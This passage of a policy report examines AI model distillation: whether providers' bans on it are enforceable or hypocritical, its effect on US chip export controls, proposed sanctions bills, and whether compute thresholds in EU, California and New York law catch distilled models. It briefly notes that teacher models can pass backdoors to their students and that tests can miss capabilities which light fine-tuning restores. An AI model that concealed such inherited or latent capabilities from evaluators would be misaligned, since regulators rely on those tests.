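Winning a lawsuit could also hurt a provider. Websites increasingly ban AI training in their own terms, and a precedent that made such terms enforceable could deprive AI developers of a major source of data. Losing would confirm that competitors are free to ignore the provider's bans. Henderson and Lemley suggest that these risks may explain why Google hasn't sued companies that reportedly took training data from YouTube. For now, closing accounts is cheaper than suing and carries neither risk.

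### Is the ban hypocritical?

AI developers trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, and defend this as fair use. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in forbidding others to do the same with the models' outputs.

A court ruling has given this defence some support. In June 2025 Judge Alsup, who had ruled against X, held that training Claude on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then settled the case for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Critics can reasonably ask why a company may train on books it bought but not on answers it bought.

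The providers' best answer is that their customers made a promise. Someone who opens a Claude account accepts a rule against building competitors in return for access, whereas the buyer of an ordinary book doesn't agree to any limit on what they may learn from it. Fair use is a defence against copyright claims, not against claims for breach of contract. A provider can consistently believe that anyone may learn from published text and that customers should keep their agreements.

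This principle would also limit what providers can complain about. Many websites had terms against scraping, which some AI developers may have ignored, and Reddit has sued Anthropic over the use of its content. If developers reply that they never agreed to those terms, then by the same reasoning a rival that collects ChatGPT's answers from public web pages has done nothing wrong. The principle is also less persuasive when every leading closed provider imposes much the same condition, because a developer who rejects it can't buy comparable answers elsewhere.

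Providers can also argue that a company that distills their model competes for the same customers without having paid for the research behind it. This is a serious argument for some protection, since fewer companies would fund expensive models if competitors could copy them cheaply. But writers and illustrators make the same argument about models trained on their work, and providers usually reject it.

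### Researchers and smaller developers

Terms that no court has enforced can still deter people who want to follow the rules. Henderson and Lemley write that AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, accusing them of distillation in breach of the terms. As a remedy, Newman and Sawicki propose in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026) that problematic terms be voided and that companies be penalised for accumulating unenforceable ones.

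Toner told the Senate that academics commonly distil commercial models and that people largely regard this as legitimate if the result doesn't compete commercially. But OpenAI's consumer terms contain no exemption for research, so a careful university lawyer may still advise against it.

Whether the terms allow a safety experiment depends partly on its design. The owl experiments fine-tuned OpenAI's models on text from OpenAI's models, which the 2023 exceptions allowed. Training an open-weight model on Claude's answers to see whether it picks up Claude's values is riskier. A student kept in the laboratory hardly competes with Claude, but other researchers need access to it to check the results, and a released model might compete. This may be one reason nobody has published such a test. Providers could remove the doubt with a written exemption for safety research.

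Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that smaller American developers may legally learn from Chinese open-weight models but not from GPT or Claude. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, pre-trained its Inkling model independently but used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning. If Chinese labs did distil American models, some American companies are now getting those models' skills indirectly, through Chinese models.

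Sequoia exaggerates slightly, because developers can also learn from some American open-weight models, so its point applies mainly to the strongest teachers. Sequoia proposes that American labs sell training rights to approved companies. The sales would come with audits, a delay before the newest models are included, and restrictions on dangerous biological and cyber skills. Sequoia invests in AI start-ups, so it has an interest in cheaper access to the strongest teachers.

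The difficulty is the price. A provider would want enough to cover the revenue it might lose if customers switched to the student, and a small developer could find an open-weight teacher nearly as useful and far cheaper. Sequoia suggests that the government could make such access a condition of major federal AI contracts if no voluntary market develops.

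## What does distillation do to export controls on chips?

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to leave Chinese companies with less computing power for AI. Distillation partly undoes this, because a company that is short of chips can train on answers from a model that needed far more chips to build. The company still needs its own chips to train the student, run reinforcement learning and serve customers. Reports from November 2026 suggest that losing access to either chips or teacher models delays Chinese developers, but they don't show how long each delay is. American officials have also tried to apply export law to models themselves, and members of Congress have proposed laws against distillation.

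### What the controls limit

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has expanded its controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment in stages since October 2022. The aim is to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need to develop and deploy frontier models, for both military and civilian purposes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

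Distillation helps mainly with developing a model. A finished model of a given size needs the same number of chips to answer customers' questions whether or not it was distilled from another model, although a lab can use distillation to make a smaller model that needs fewer.

### Buying the results of another's computing

In *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler and Hayum (2026) count distillation among China's main ways around the chip controls, along with smuggling, renting foreign hardware and industrial espionage. When a Chinese lab has Claude write or grade its training data, that work runs on American infrastructure and leaves the lab's own chips free for other uses. The gains can also spread, because once one Chinese lab has built them into an open-weight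 model, other labs can distil that model without dealing with an American provider.

The computing that goes into writing the answers is the smaller part of what the lab gets. Generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses. Suppose the teacher uses 200 billion parameters per token and writes 400 billion tokens, the upper estimate of what Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained from Claude. That takes

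$$2 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (4 \times 10^{11}) = 1.6 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. DeepSeek used roughly 20 times as many to pre-train V3, the base of R1. The larger benefit comes from the teacher's own training, and from all the failed experiments that preceded it, which the distiller never had to run.

### Why a distiller still needs chips

Training a student model on a teacher's text takes far less compute than pre-training the student. DeepSeek spent about 2.7 million chip-hours pre-training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the same compute per token, fine-tuning V3 on 4 billion tokens, the amount Epoch AI estimates for distilling R1, would take about 730 chip-hours, and 400 billion tokens would take about 73,000. A small developer can skip pre-training by starting from someone else's open-weight model, but a lab that wants to lead has to build its own base model and then run long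 reinforcement learning.

Remler and Hayum accept this too. They want the US to keep and strengthen its chip controls because computing power limits how much distilled text Chinese labs can train on and how widely they can deploy the resulting models.

The disagreement is partly about whether distillation replaces chips or makes them more productive. Let C be a lab's own computing power and E the amount it would need to do equally well without a teacher. Distillation might add a fixed amount T, or it might multiply what the lab already has by a factor m:

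$$E_{\text{add}} = C + T, \qquad E_{\text{mult}} = mC$$

Suppose a leading American lab has 100 units of computing power and a Chinese lab has 10. Distillation could let the Chinese lab do as well as if it had 30, either by adding 20 units (T = 20) or by tripling what it has (m = 3). Now suppose new controls take away half of its chips. If distillation adds, the lab's effective computing power falls from 30 to 25, a loss of only a sixth. If distillation multiplies, it falls from 30 to 15, the same proportional loss as without distillation.

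Multiplication is probably closer to the truth for a general-purpose model. A lab has to train on the answers to benefit from them, and a model that starts with good examples gets more out of each hour of reinforcement learning. Addition may fit better for a narrow skill that fine-tuning can teach almost by itself. The drawback of multiplication for supporters of the controls is that leaks matter more, since every chip that a Chinese lab smuggles or rents becomes three times as useful in this example.

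The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that chip controls gave the US its edge and that distillation is one of several workarounds Beijing has used to close the gap. That may be right, but it is hard to disprove, because a supporter of the controls can credit them when the gap is wide and blame distillation when it is narrow. Better evidence would come from how Chinese labs fare when chips or teacher models become scarcer, as both did in autumn 2026.

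### The November rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies have used advanced Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres in other countries. Such chips were crucial to the development of Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to a report in The Information summarised by Cornelißen (*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, 2026). The Commerce Department says its rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments in this way (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

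The rule regulates the chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports or transfers the covered chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule also applies if the owner of chips already abroad starts using them for such customers.

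"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the limit is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 760$$

chips. Cornelißen gives it as about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s.

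Running continuously, 750 H100s could repeat V3's pre-training in about five months, or fine-tune V3 on 4 billion tokens in about an hour. The limit therefore seriously hinders a lab that wants to train a frontier model abroad, but not one that only wants to distil a teacher into an existing model.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion to China, though it exempts many buyers with American headquarters. Linked data centres count as one towards the limit. BIS will accept public comments until January 19, and Morrison Foerster expects the limit and how linked sites are added up to be key issues in them. A lab might try to rent a little under the limit at each of several unconnected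 sites. This would work better for reinforcement learning, where models can make many of their attempts independently, than for pre-training, where the chips constantly exchange results.

### Two restrictions at once

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese labs were behind schedule (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter said Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of them said the delay was partly due to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and that the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely.

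These restrictions are hard to tell apart because each makes the other worse. A lab that can't get worked solutions from a teacher has to produce them by sampling its own model, which uses more of the chips it is also losing. If distillation multiplies a lab's computing power, the time needed to finish a model is

$$t = \frac{W}{mC}$$

where W is the amount of work. Take a lab that needs six months with m = 3. If safeguards cut m to 2, it needs nine months. If it keeps its teacher but loses half its chips, it needs 12, and if both happen it needs 18. The safeguards account for three months of the delay if we count them first, and for six if we count them second. An outsider who knows only that the lab now takes 18 months can't even tell that both restrictions mattered, since losing the teacher completely (m = 1) would have produced the same delay with no loss of chips.

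The chip rule is unlikely to have caused Z.ai to miss its November target. It took effect only 11 days before the end of that month and gave existing data centres another three months, though some may have turned away Chinese customers in anticipation. Anthropic's stricter rules on hidden reasoning, introduced from the end of August, are a more plausible cause. But GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the 750-billion-parameter model behind Z.ai's GLM-5.4, and large projects often run late for ordinary reasons.

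Insiders are good sources for a lab's schedule but weaker ones for the causes of a delay. Two people agreed on Z.ai's schedule, and the public can confirm that GLM-5.5 hasn't come out. But even an engineer at Z.ai couldn't know for certain when the model would have been ready without the safeguards, and employees may prefer to blame Washington or Anthropic rather than their own mistakes. Only one person said safeguards held up GLM-5.5, and only as part of the reason. Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast that assumes it loses all its overseas computing, which hasn't happened. Still, a lab that expects to take twice as long without rented chips evidently doesn't think distillation can replace them.

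A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards had slowed the company's work and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The switch suggests that Moonshot still finds American teacher models useful. But because Moonshot could switch, the delays so far don't show what would happen if it had no American models to distill.

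Cornelißen, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that Chinese models' lag behind American ones could grow to nine months, from between three and six, if distillation became impossible. This is an informed guess by people who would have to do the catching up, and it implies a real but limited setback.

Z.ai and Moonshot may provide a better comparison in 2027. Moonshot rents its training computers abroad and is looking for more capacity in Europe, while Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. If the chip rule matters most, Moonshot should slow down much more than Z.ai after February. Two companies are a small sample and differ in many other ways, but comparing them would be more informative than looking at either company's delay alone.

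### Can export law cover a model or its answers?

Chip controls apply to shipments of physical goods. For AI models, the government could try to control the parameters, access to the model, or its answers, and the law is different for each.

Parameters are the easiest to treat as an export, because a company can send them as a file. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) placed the parameters of certain advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration announced four months later that it wouldn't enforce the framework, and the November 2026 chip rule formally removed the control. Keeping the control wouldn't have stopped distillation, because a distiller never receives the teacher's parameters.

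BIS has usually treated access differently. In early June 2026, Remler and Hayum wrote that the bureau didn't consider cloud computing or answers from a paid interface to be "controlled items". But on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before it exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The law firm describes the extension of export controls to both models and access to them as unprecedented.

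The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order was therefore about direct use, but it also cut off anyone distilling the two models.

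It isn't clear that Lutnick had the power to do this. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order stretched laws on transfers of sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model. The government didn't publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, which made it harder for outsiders to assess. Lutnick withdrew the controls after BIS reassessed the risk of diversion, according to a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and the models returned on July 1. The episode showed that the government can get a company to shut off a model within a day, but not whether a court would have upheld the order.

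An order like this would be an overly broad way to prevent distillation. The June order kept distillers out only because it blocked everyone's access, and a licence requirement doesn't help Anthropic recognise the false accounts and resellers that distillers use.

A model's answers are the hardest thing for export controls to cover. Export law covers technical information about controlled goods, so a model's detailed instructions for making a restricted weapon part might need a licence, just as an engineer's would. But most of what a distiller wants is ordinary mathematics, code and planning. A rule broad enough to cover those answers would also cover much of what American software companies and universities routinely send abroad.

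Congress could settle the question of access by passing the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled items. Remler and Hayum read the bill as covering access through cloud services and paid interfaces to models. Until it becomes law, BIS has to rely on indirect methods such as the November rule, or on broad readings of its powers such as Lutnick's.

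### Bills, sanctions and recommendations

Other proposals target distillation directly. The table gives the latest status that each proposal's supporters or observers have reported. It draws on Remler and Hayum, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) and Zhou.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
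|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) | Require regular assessments of distillation campaigns and a public list of those responsible; authorise sanctions | Approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on April 22, 2026; not yet law |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Announced in October 2026 |
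| Entity List designation | Require a licence for exports of controlled goods to the listed companies | None for distillation by mid-October 2026 |
| Emergency order on AI services | Ban American companies from providing AI services to named foreign companies | Proposed in June 2026 |

The committee's vote on H.R. 8283 was unanimous. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, to pass the bill. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, so supporters may soon have to start again.

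The AI Cyber Defense Act, the mildest of these proposals, would first require NIST to define a "distillation attack" and separate it from the ordinary sharing that helps open-weight developers. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman and one of the sponsors, told CyberScoop that China has chosen to stay six to 12 months behind, copy American models for "5 to 10% of the spend", and overtake when American investment falters. He gave no source for the figure. The idea that Chinese labs are holding back by choice also fits poorly with Moonshot's search for rented chips, which suggests the company would use more computing power if it could get it.

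IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* goes further, recommending that the US government consider penalties for DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and their leaders under a 2022 law on the theft of intellectual property. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, saying that officials were finding watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. By mid-October, the threat hadn't led to any Entity List designations.

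Putting a company on the Entity List might do less than supporters of the move hope. If BIS doesn't treat a model's answers as controlled items, an American provider could still legally answer a listed company's questions. Being listed may have slowed Z.ai down, but it still released GLM-5.3 afterward, the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks that NIST had seen. Remler and Hayum therefore propose an emergency order that would ban American companies from serving named Chinese labs and freeze the assets of the resellers that supply them. If the labs continued, the government would freeze their assets too.

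The House chairmen's November report is mainly about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its examples include Airbnb and DoorDash (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The House Homeland Security Committee groups the report's recommendations under five aims: building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running, sharing threat information, penalizing "illicit extraction", and setting lasting rules with allies. The recommendations are proposals to Congress and the administration and have no legal force.

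### The case against

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that the US government should punish fraud and leave distillation alone. He writes that a ban on distillation couldn't work because anyone who can see a model's answers can turn them into training data. Even if American labs could make all their models impossible to distil, he argues, this would protect two or three companies at the expense of every other developer. He supports sanctions on labs that use networks of false accounts, but expects that ending such campaigns would slow Chinese progress rather than stop it.

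H.R. 8283 draws the line less clearly, according to critics cited in the Taiwanese report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). They say the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. An American company could then widen federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. The critics want the bill to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic copying of a model's capabilities.

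Another problem is that the bill's public list could depend on accusations from AI companies that compete with the accused. The bill's critics want a public summary of the evidence in each case, and Fedasiuk wants a government centre or another independent body to learn to verify distillation for itself. The expense would be small compared with the harm of sanctioning the wrong company, and independent verification would also make correct accusations more persuasive to allies.

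The harm to open research would probably be indirect. H.R. 8283 targets entities linked to countries of concern, so an American professor who distils Claude is unlikely to face sanctions. But a Chinese university that published a small experiment using o1's answers might face them if its work broke OpenAI's terms. Researchers there could stop naming the models they distil to protect themselves, and outsiders would then lose some of the best public evidence of how Chinese developers use American models. American researchers might also avoid working with them. The bill's critics want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

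Sanctions and chip controls may also strengthen the system they are meant to weaken. An essay in Lawfare argues that as resources become scarcer, Chinese companies depend more on the state for them and have more reason to adopt its priorities. Moonshot's plan to approach Chinese chipmakers fits this argument, though it doesn't show that Moonshot has moved closer to the government. Supporters of the controls could reply that Beijing was determined to build a domestic chip industry anyway.

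China could respond by limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, which the House chairmen write that Beijing has reportedly considered. This would hurt American companies that rely on cheap Chinese models, and developers such as Thinking Machines Lab that have used them as teachers. Models already downloaded would keep working, so the damage would come gradually as newer models stayed in China.

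Negotiation has produced little so far, and the Chengdu talks in July 2026 ended without specific commitments from China. A narrow agreement based on Fedasiuk's distinction might still be possible, since both governments could act against false accounts and stolen credentials without agreeing on what a customer may do with a model's answers.

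## Do rules based on training compute still catch distilled models?

The European Union, California and New York use training compute to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny. Distillation weakens this approach, because a student can be more capable than its own training compute suggests. The EU counts the compute a teacher uses to generate the student's training data, but not the far larger amount that went into training the teacher. New York enacted a definition that named distillation, then dropped it before the law took effect. The largest students may exceed the EU's threshold anyway, but the American thresholds are ten times higher.

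### Why laws count compute

Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and developers have to plan their computing before training starts. A compute threshold can therefore identify a powerful model before anyone is able to test it. For many language models, training compute is roughly

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but the most suitable one at present.

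Suppose distillation lets a student perform as well as an ordinary model trained with s times as much compute. A threshold T then misses students that perform at or above the level it was meant to catch when

$$\frac{T}{s} \le C \le T$$

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that s could be as high as about 10. With the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the gap would run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

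Their estimate is rough. In one set of experiments they cite, the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, which makes s only 2.5. They get to 10 partly from students about a tenth of their teacher's size, but a smaller student is often weaker too. They acknowledge that these experiments were not designed to measure compute savings. The saving probably also differs between skills, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest, so no single value of s will fit a whole model.

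### What the EU counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can apply the same obligations to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

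Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider that trains a student on non-public synthetic data should include in the total the compute used to generate that data, including any answers it threw away. The total doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher or to generate publicly available synthetic data. The guidelines don't mention on-policy distillation, but their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which would probably include the teacher's scoring.

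Generating the teacher's outputs adds little compute, as an illustrative example shows. The example uses the 16 million exchanges cited in Anthropic's February accusations. It assumes that each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, or 32 billion in total, and that the teacher uses 100 billion parameters per token and the student 30 billion. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. The last two rows also assume that the student was pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens and the teacher on 30 trillion.

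| Work | FLOP | Share of 10²⁵ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes the answers | 6.4 × 10²¹ | 0.064 |
| Student trains on the answers | 5.8 × 10²¹ | 0.058 |
| Student's pre-training | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 27 |
| Teacher's pre-training | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 180 |

The distillation itself uses compute equal to about 0.12% of the threshold. If the distiller kept only one answer in ten, the teacher would have to generate ten times as many, but generating them would still take only 0.64% of the threshold. Outsiders usually don't know the size of a closed teacher, but even a large error in estimating it would hardly change the student's total. This student would exceed the threshold only if the teacher's own training compute were counted, and the guidelines exclude it.

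Under a separate rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models classed as posing systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

Training on Claude's answers doesn't modify Claude, so the criterion compares a company's fine-tuning compute with the compute used to train its base model. A company that started from DeepSeek's V3 would have to fine-tune it on nearly 5 trillion tokens to meet the criterion, a third of the number used in V3's pre-training. Even the 400 billion tokens that Moonshot and MiniMax may have got from Claude would be less than 3% of that pre-training total. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the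 criterion now and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

Pistillo and Villalobos also describe an "incognito" teacher, which a developer trains above the threshold and never releases, selling only a student that falls below it. The guidelines are unclear about this case. They treat whatever a provider develops from its own large pre-training run, including through distillation, as the same model. On that reading, the student would have the same duties as its teacher. But a student with its own pre-training run might count as a new model, and its compute total wouldn't include the teacher's training. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice might eventually have to decide.

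### California and New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law doesn't mention distillation or specify whether the compute a teacher uses to generate training text counts, though in the example above that compute would be less than 0.01% of the threshold. Developers of frontier models must publish a report on each new one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

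New York's RAISE Act originally went further. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), it also covered models made from a frontier model through "knowledge distillation" if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

An amendment removed this provision and a separate condition that a frontier model's compute cost more than $100 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier model the same way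 California's law does.

The deleted provision might not have caught much. Skadden's summary applies the $5 million condition to the cost of the distillation itself. DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply a price of about $2 per chip-hour, so fine-tuning V3 on 400 billion tokens would cost only around $150,000. If the condition covered the student's whole training, a model like V3, at about $5.6 million, would have barely met it. But the definition also required the student to be smaller than its teacher, which a large lab's flagship model might not be.

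### Counting the teacher's training

Pistillo and Villalobos propose that if a teacher is above the threshold, its student should be subject to the same rules, however little compute the student used. This would catch the student in the example and the students of incognito teachers. It would also catch a university's tiny model that learned some mathematics from a frontier model and poses no comparable risk.

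A rule that also counted the teacher's training compute would still miss the students of teachers that were trained efficiently. Pre-training R1's base model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, so the rule probably wouldn't cover R1's students.

Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a teacher. A student may learn from several models, one of which was itself a student, and the training data for almost any new base model includes some chatbot answers from the web. Checking would be difficult because closed providers seldom publish their training compute, and a company that distils a rival's model without permission has reason to hide it.

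Their other proposal is to lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. A regulator would then need to know only that the developer used a teacher, not how much compute went into it. The student in the example would exceed the EU's reduced threshold of 10²⁴. But since most developers now train on some synthetic data, this could lower the threshold for nearly everyone except those who conceal their use of it.

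### Testing the student

Capability tests measure a model's skills regardless of where they came from. British and American government testers measured the cyber skills of GLM-5.2 without having to establish whether it had learned them from another model. A good test would identify dangerous student models of any size without flagging harmless ones.

But tests cover only the skills that someone thought to include, and they come after the developer has trained the model. They can also miss a capability that a little fine-tuning would bring out, as it did in the models that had supposedly unlearned Korean. Anyone can do that fine-tuning on an open-weight student after the official tests.

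The AI Act makes capability the legal standard and uses training compute as a proxy for it. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission interprets this as a level that rises with the frontier. A student that always trails the frontier by half a year might never meet the definition, even if it can do things that were alarming when a frontier model first did them. For distilled models, it would be better to test against a fixed level of dangerous ability.

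Regulators can run such tests if they have access and enough skilled staff. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before the Commission gained the power to evaluate models on August 2, 2026. The Commission also gave lower priority in 2026 to drawing up detailed criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

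### Regulating the company

A law could also place duties on large AI developers and apply them to all their powerful models. That would cover the small models a company distils from its own large ones, however little compute their training used. The law could define "large" by revenue or research spending, which are fairly easy to check from audited accounts, at least for companies that have to publish them.

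California and New York consider revenue but still rely on training compute. Their strictest duties apply only to companies that have high revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and the required reports cover only models above that threshold. Even without the compute condition, a revenue rule would miss a small company with an unusually capable student model. California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

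Lawmakers could also place a duty on the teacher's developer. An early version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have required developers to describe how they test whether their model could "be used to create another foundation model" in a way that produces critical risk. The final law doesn't list this requirement. Such a duty could push providers to test their defences against distillation, and a regulator could inspect the results. It wouldn't cover students of foreign teachers outside the law's scope, and no provider can foresee everything a distiller will add to the teacher's answers.

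### Naming the teachers

Regulators would know from disclosure which models to look at more closely, though disclosure alone wouldn't make a student safer. Users could also learn of inherited flaws, especially when a provider later discovers a backdoor or other serious fault in the teacher.

Some of the legal basis already exists. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's template for the summary includes a section on synthetic data and the models that generated it. California also requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, as CalMatters notes on its SB 53 page.

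Honest developers would probably disclose which models they used as teachers. The companies accused of using false accounts have more reason not to, because naming Claude could amount to admitting that they breached Anthropic's terms. Confidential disclosure to a regulator would reduce that problem but not remove it. Developers also can't name every model whose answers entered their training data through the web.

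A regulator could check a developer's statement against its training records and the account logs of the alleged teacher's provider. Examining the student alone would seldom show whether the statement was true. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If a developer's records contradicted what it told the regulator, the false statement could itself be grounds for a penalty.

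### Are the largest students above the thresholds anyway?

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the students most likely to cause serious harm are large models whose own training uses a lot of compute. Distillation provides only a small part of their training data, so it does little to keep them under the threshold. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to exceed the EU's threshold within months.

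This reply works well for the EU but less well for the American laws. For example, a student that uses 60 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is just above the EU's threshold but only about a ninth of California's. A model's total size doesn't determine whether it crosses a threshold, because very large models such as Kimi K3 use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

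The reply also does not cover small student models with one dangerous skill, where distillation may save the most compute. A developer could take an open-weight model, train it further on a teacher's data and with specialised reinforcement learning, and stay below every threshold.

The EU's threshold may also change. Bertuzzi writes that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and the Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the threshold among the amendments that took effect in July. Raising the threshold would exclude many models no longer near the frontier, but also some large students that now exceed it, and the Commission would have to rely more on designating models individually.

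By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions. It must consider whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered. That requirement favours revenue and capability tests over any rule that depends on knowing which models taught the student.
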